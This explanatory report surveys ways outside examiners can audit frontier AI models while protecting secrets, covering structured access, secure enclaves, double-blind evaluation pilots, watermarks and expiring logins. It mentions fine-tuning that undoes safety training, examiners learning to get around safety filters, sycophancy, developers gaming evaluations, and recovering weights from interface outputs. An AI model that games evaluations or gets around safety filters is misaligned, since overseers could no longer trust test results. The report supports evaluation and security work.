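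With white-box access, an examiner can use the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a forbidden answer. The examiner can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

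They also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an examiner wants to show that a model doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the examiner can only collect examples in which it didn't. White-box access also lets the examiner check whether the numbers inside the model differ depending on whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If there is no such difference, the model is unlikely to be treating liberals and conservatives differently. That is stronger evidence, although the tools for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

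When lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for code than for weights, because most of the stronger tests they describe need the model itself.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they could miss deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, which might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues stress that these prices are very uncertain. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. The two highest levels would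 require access to nearly everything a company does.

Deeper access can also leak more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an examiner who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn how to get around them. A criminal could use the examiner's notes to do the same. An examiner who works for several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with safeguards that other industries already use.

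### Redaction and splitting the work

A developer can start by removing secrets from a document before sending it. Records of its own safety tests, for example, might name specific pathogens or describe weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting such details when the examiner doesn't need them to understand the results.

Redaction leaves the rest of the document exposed, and the examiner can't check what is missing. A developer could also remove an embarrassing result and call it a secret. An auditor can limit this by reading the full version and confirming that the redacted one is fair.

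Sometimes the developer can replace a secret with a less revealing fact. An examiner needs to know that the model it tested is the one the developer later releases, but it doesn't need to see the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number instead. OpenAI once told METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This gave METR some useful context without revealing the results, but METR had to trust OpenAI's statement.

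A developer can also split work so that no vendor holds all of it. Suppose it divides its tax questions equally among four vendors, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year. Using four such vendors instead of one raises the chance that thieves steal some of the questions that year from 2 to nearly 8 per cent, but cuts the chance that they steal all of them from 2 per cent to about one in six million.

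The developer still loses the same share of its questions on average, so splitting helps most when a complete set is worth much more to a thief than its parts. Splitting raises the risk of theft for anything that all the vendors need, such as shared grading instructions, because a thief can then steal it from any of the four.

Auditors can also divide their work, with one team examining security and another examining the model. But the teams may then miss a fault that only shows up when someone looks at both.

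### Inspection on the developer's premises

An auditor who visits the developer can read documents and run tests on the developer's computers. Homewood and colleagues describe precautions from other industries: a special room for reading documents, a record of each item taken in or out, an escort, and a log of the files each reviewer opens. Charnock and colleagues add a ban on wireless connections for devices that don't belong to the company.

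If everyone follows the rules, no copy leaves the developer's building, and a thief who breaks into the auditor's office finds only the auditor's notes. The developer may want to check those notes before the auditor leaves, because they could contain the secret. A search cannot remove what the auditor remembers, such as a short training method.

People can remember secrets they have read even if they keep no copies. Companies considering a merger partly solve this problem by appointing a "clean team", whose members may read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could similarly keep staff who had read one developer's training methods off work for that developer's rivals.

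The auditor has to travel and can work only when the room is available. But Casper and colleagues expect on-site auditors to work more flexibly and efficiently than remote ones, because auditors on site can have unrestricted access to the model. However, a developer that logs everything on its computers can see what the auditor is testing.

### Structured access

Structured access lets outside examiners run tests of their choice on a model through a controlled interface, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The interface returns only the outputs that the developer allows. The simplest version is an ordinary API that returns the model's answers. A more advanced interface could let examiners fine-tune the model or run almost any white-box test on it without being able to download it.

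To write such a test, the examiner needs to know what the model's inputs and outputs look like. The developer can provide a fake model or dataset in the same format as the real one. The examiner writes and corrects the test on the fake version, then submits the code for the developer to approve and run on the real one. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, makes free software for this called PySyft. With its help, EleutherAI, a research group, showed that outsiders could run their own tests on a language model's unpublished training data without seeing the data directly.

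Keeping the weights on the developer's machines doesn't always keep them secret, because some outputs reveal them indirectly. A layer of a model multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a tiny layer has two weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, and the interface shows what goes in and what comes out:

- Inputs of 2 and 1 produce 7, so 2w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 7.
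- Inputs of 1 and 1 produce 4, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 4.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w<sub>1</sub> = 3, which leaves w<sub>2</sub> = 1. A real layer may take in 10,000 numbers, but about 10,000 suitable observations would in principle be enough to calculate all its weights. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Showing an auditor a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but showing certain calculations made with the full set could reveal the rest.

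Even the scores behind a model's answers can reveal part of its design. Before choosing each word or piece of a word, the model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability score. It might calculate 100,000 of these scores from a list of only 8,000 numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the length of that shorter list, which is part of the secret architecture.

A developer can protect itself by hiding the scores, which show how likely the model is to give each answer, but this slows the examiner's work. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An examiner who can see the scores learns this from one query. An examiner who sees only the chosen answer might ask 100 times and still typically be off by four or five percentage points. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could plausibly deal with the risk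 from showing the scores. A contract may be enough for an honest examiner, but it wouldn't bind a thief using the examiner's login.

### The examiner's secrets

With an ordinary API, the developer can read every question the examiner sends, and some may end up in the next model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models examined.

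An examiner may also need to hide how it scores the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of a developer gaming the test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised official test conditions and polluted less during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, since it usually knows when an outside test is happening and controls the model throughout.

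Examiners have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their questions, but they can't easily check that a developer is keeping such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, therefore withheld their most secret questions when they tested OpenAI's o3 model and used a set they were more willing to expose.

Secrecy also hinders the examiner. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. The developer also has a legitimate reason to watch, because it needs to know that the examiner is staying within the agreed limits.

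One solution Bucknall and colleagues suggest for this mutual privacy problem is a neutral intermediary that can see everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and it would become another attractive target for thieves, especially if it worked for several developers.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could do the intermediary's job with hardware. A common illustration involves two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to a sealed computer, which announces the answer and erases both figures. In an AI test, the developer would send the weights and the examiner would send the questions. Trask and colleagues describe how this works:

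1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for checking its digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Whoever owns the machine can't read the key.
3. The chip signs a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from all the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to.
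4. The developer and the examiner send in their secrets over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down, destroying the key.

The fingerprint is useful only if the two sides know what the software does, because a program that copied the weights to an outsider would also have a valid fingerprint. Most of the software therefore has to be open for inspection, and anyone should be able to rebuild it and get the same fingerprint.

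Both sides may also want to hide parts of their own code. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The examiner can then accept the developer's secret program without reading it.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, took part in a small trial in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. Both sides could read the test code, and the examiner could see the model's architecture. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but neither had a real secret at stake.

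A pilot that Google announced on 27 August 2026 did involve real secrets. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps private. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. The examiners couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this was the first such test of an advanced closed model.

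The pilot is good evidence that the method can satisfy a large developer's lawyers and security staff. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for the largest models, which run on many processors at once. The report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between those processors could leak information about a model. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to put the weights of its best models in an enclave on a machine it doesn't control.

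Enclaves also require trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection could fail if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer worked together against a user. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the examiners had no independent cloud company to rely on. Their protection from Google depended on the chip makers and on their own checks of the software.

Enclaves slow the work by less than 5 per cent. Preparation is a bigger burden because examiners have to settle in advance which code will run and what output may leave the enclave. If a result is surprising, they have to get new code approved before they can try something else.

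### Expiring logins and deletion dates

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving examiners accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what each person's work requires. A stolen login then stops working even if nobody notices the theft. The theft of METR's API key might have cost far less if the key had expired after a day. But if METR had put each new key on the same unprotected computer, the thieves could have taken those too.

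An early expiry date can also cut an examination short. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of a model, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside examiners had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can allow a long examination and still use short-lived logins by renewing the examiner's login every morning for 20 days, after checking that the examiner still needs it.

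A deletion date limits how long a file is exposed to theft, just as an expiry date limits how long a login can be misused. If an examiner has a steady 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, a file that it deletes after a month faces a risk of about 0.17 per cent. Deletion can't undo an earlier theft, and the developer can't easily confirm that the examiner has deleted every backup.

The examiner may also need the file later to defend its findings or let another auditor repeat the work. It could return the file to the developer and keep only its hash. If a dispute arose, the developer would produce the file, and the examiner could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

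### Watermarks

To watermark model weights, a developer changes many of them in a different pattern for each recipient, keeping the changes too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the recorded patterns to find out which recipient it came from.

The same method works for documents. A developer can vary the wording slightly in each copy, or plant a unique false password in each one and wait for somebody to try it. Dragos similarly used planted keys to find out which hosts were losing customers' prompts.

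A watermark adds almost no work for the examiner, but it doesn't make theft any harder. It may discourage an employee who fears being caught. A thief who breaks into a careful customer's network has less to fear, because the mark in the leaked copy identifies only the customer. Further training or quantisation may damage the mark, and two recipients who compare their versions can see where the copies differ. Secret methods are even harder to trace, because a competitor can use an idea without copying the words that described it.

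### Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an outside examiner wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. The examiner has 400 secret questions and asks each one 25 times, producing 10,000 answers. The developer provides a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What sits on the examiner's servers | What the developer can see |
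|---|---|---|
| Developer sends a copy | Weights, software to run them, questions, marking guide, 10,000 answers and scores | Only what the examiner reports |
| Structured access through an API | A login, questions, marking guide, 10,000 answers and scores | Every question and answer, unless it keeps a promise not to look |
| Secure enclave that releases only totals | Questions, marking guide, test code and total scores | The approved code and whichever results both sides agreed to share |

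A thief who stole the copy could run the unsafe model indefinitely. If the European Commission ever used its power to demand weights and received a copy, its servers would carry the same risk as the examiner's in the first row. With structured access, a thief could use the stolen login only until the developer cancelled it, but could keep the 10,000 answers, some of which might be dangerous in themselves.

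With the enclave, the thief would get no weights, login or answers. But the examiner's questions and marking guide might contain hazardous information, and neither structured access nor an enclave protects the originals on the examiner's servers. The examiner could keep the originals on a computer with no internet connection and connect it to the enclave only for the test.

The enclave also makes the answers harder to judge. A program inside it can mark multiple-choice questions, but a biologist may have to read a longer answer to decide whether the instructions would work. The enclave could release only the answers that are hardest for the program to mark. The examiner's servers would then hold perhaps a few hundred answers instead of 10,000, though these might include some of the most dangerous.

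### Which methods are in use in 2026

Examiners routinely test models through developers' APIs, usually under contract and sometimes with a promise that the developer won't log their questions. Redaction is also common. Reading rooms and clean teams are well established in other industries. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would bring regular on-site work to AI, but the promise is too recent to judge. The Mistral leak showed that at least one developer has watermarked copies for customers, but how many others do so isn't public.

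Interfaces that give outsiders broad white-box access without a copy of the model are much less common, and enclaves are still at the trial stage. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably had to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers could rely on them at scale. Seven months later, the Google pilot addressed part of that concern, but for a small model.

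CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop tests that protect both sides' information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it ran a test correctly without revealing the model's weights. The versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in 2025 protected the developer but didn't keep the examiner's questions secret, because they assumed that the developer could see the whole test.

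Brundage and colleagues estimated that their third level of assurance might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. They acknowledged that even at those levels, it would be hard to rule out something as simple as an employee carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.
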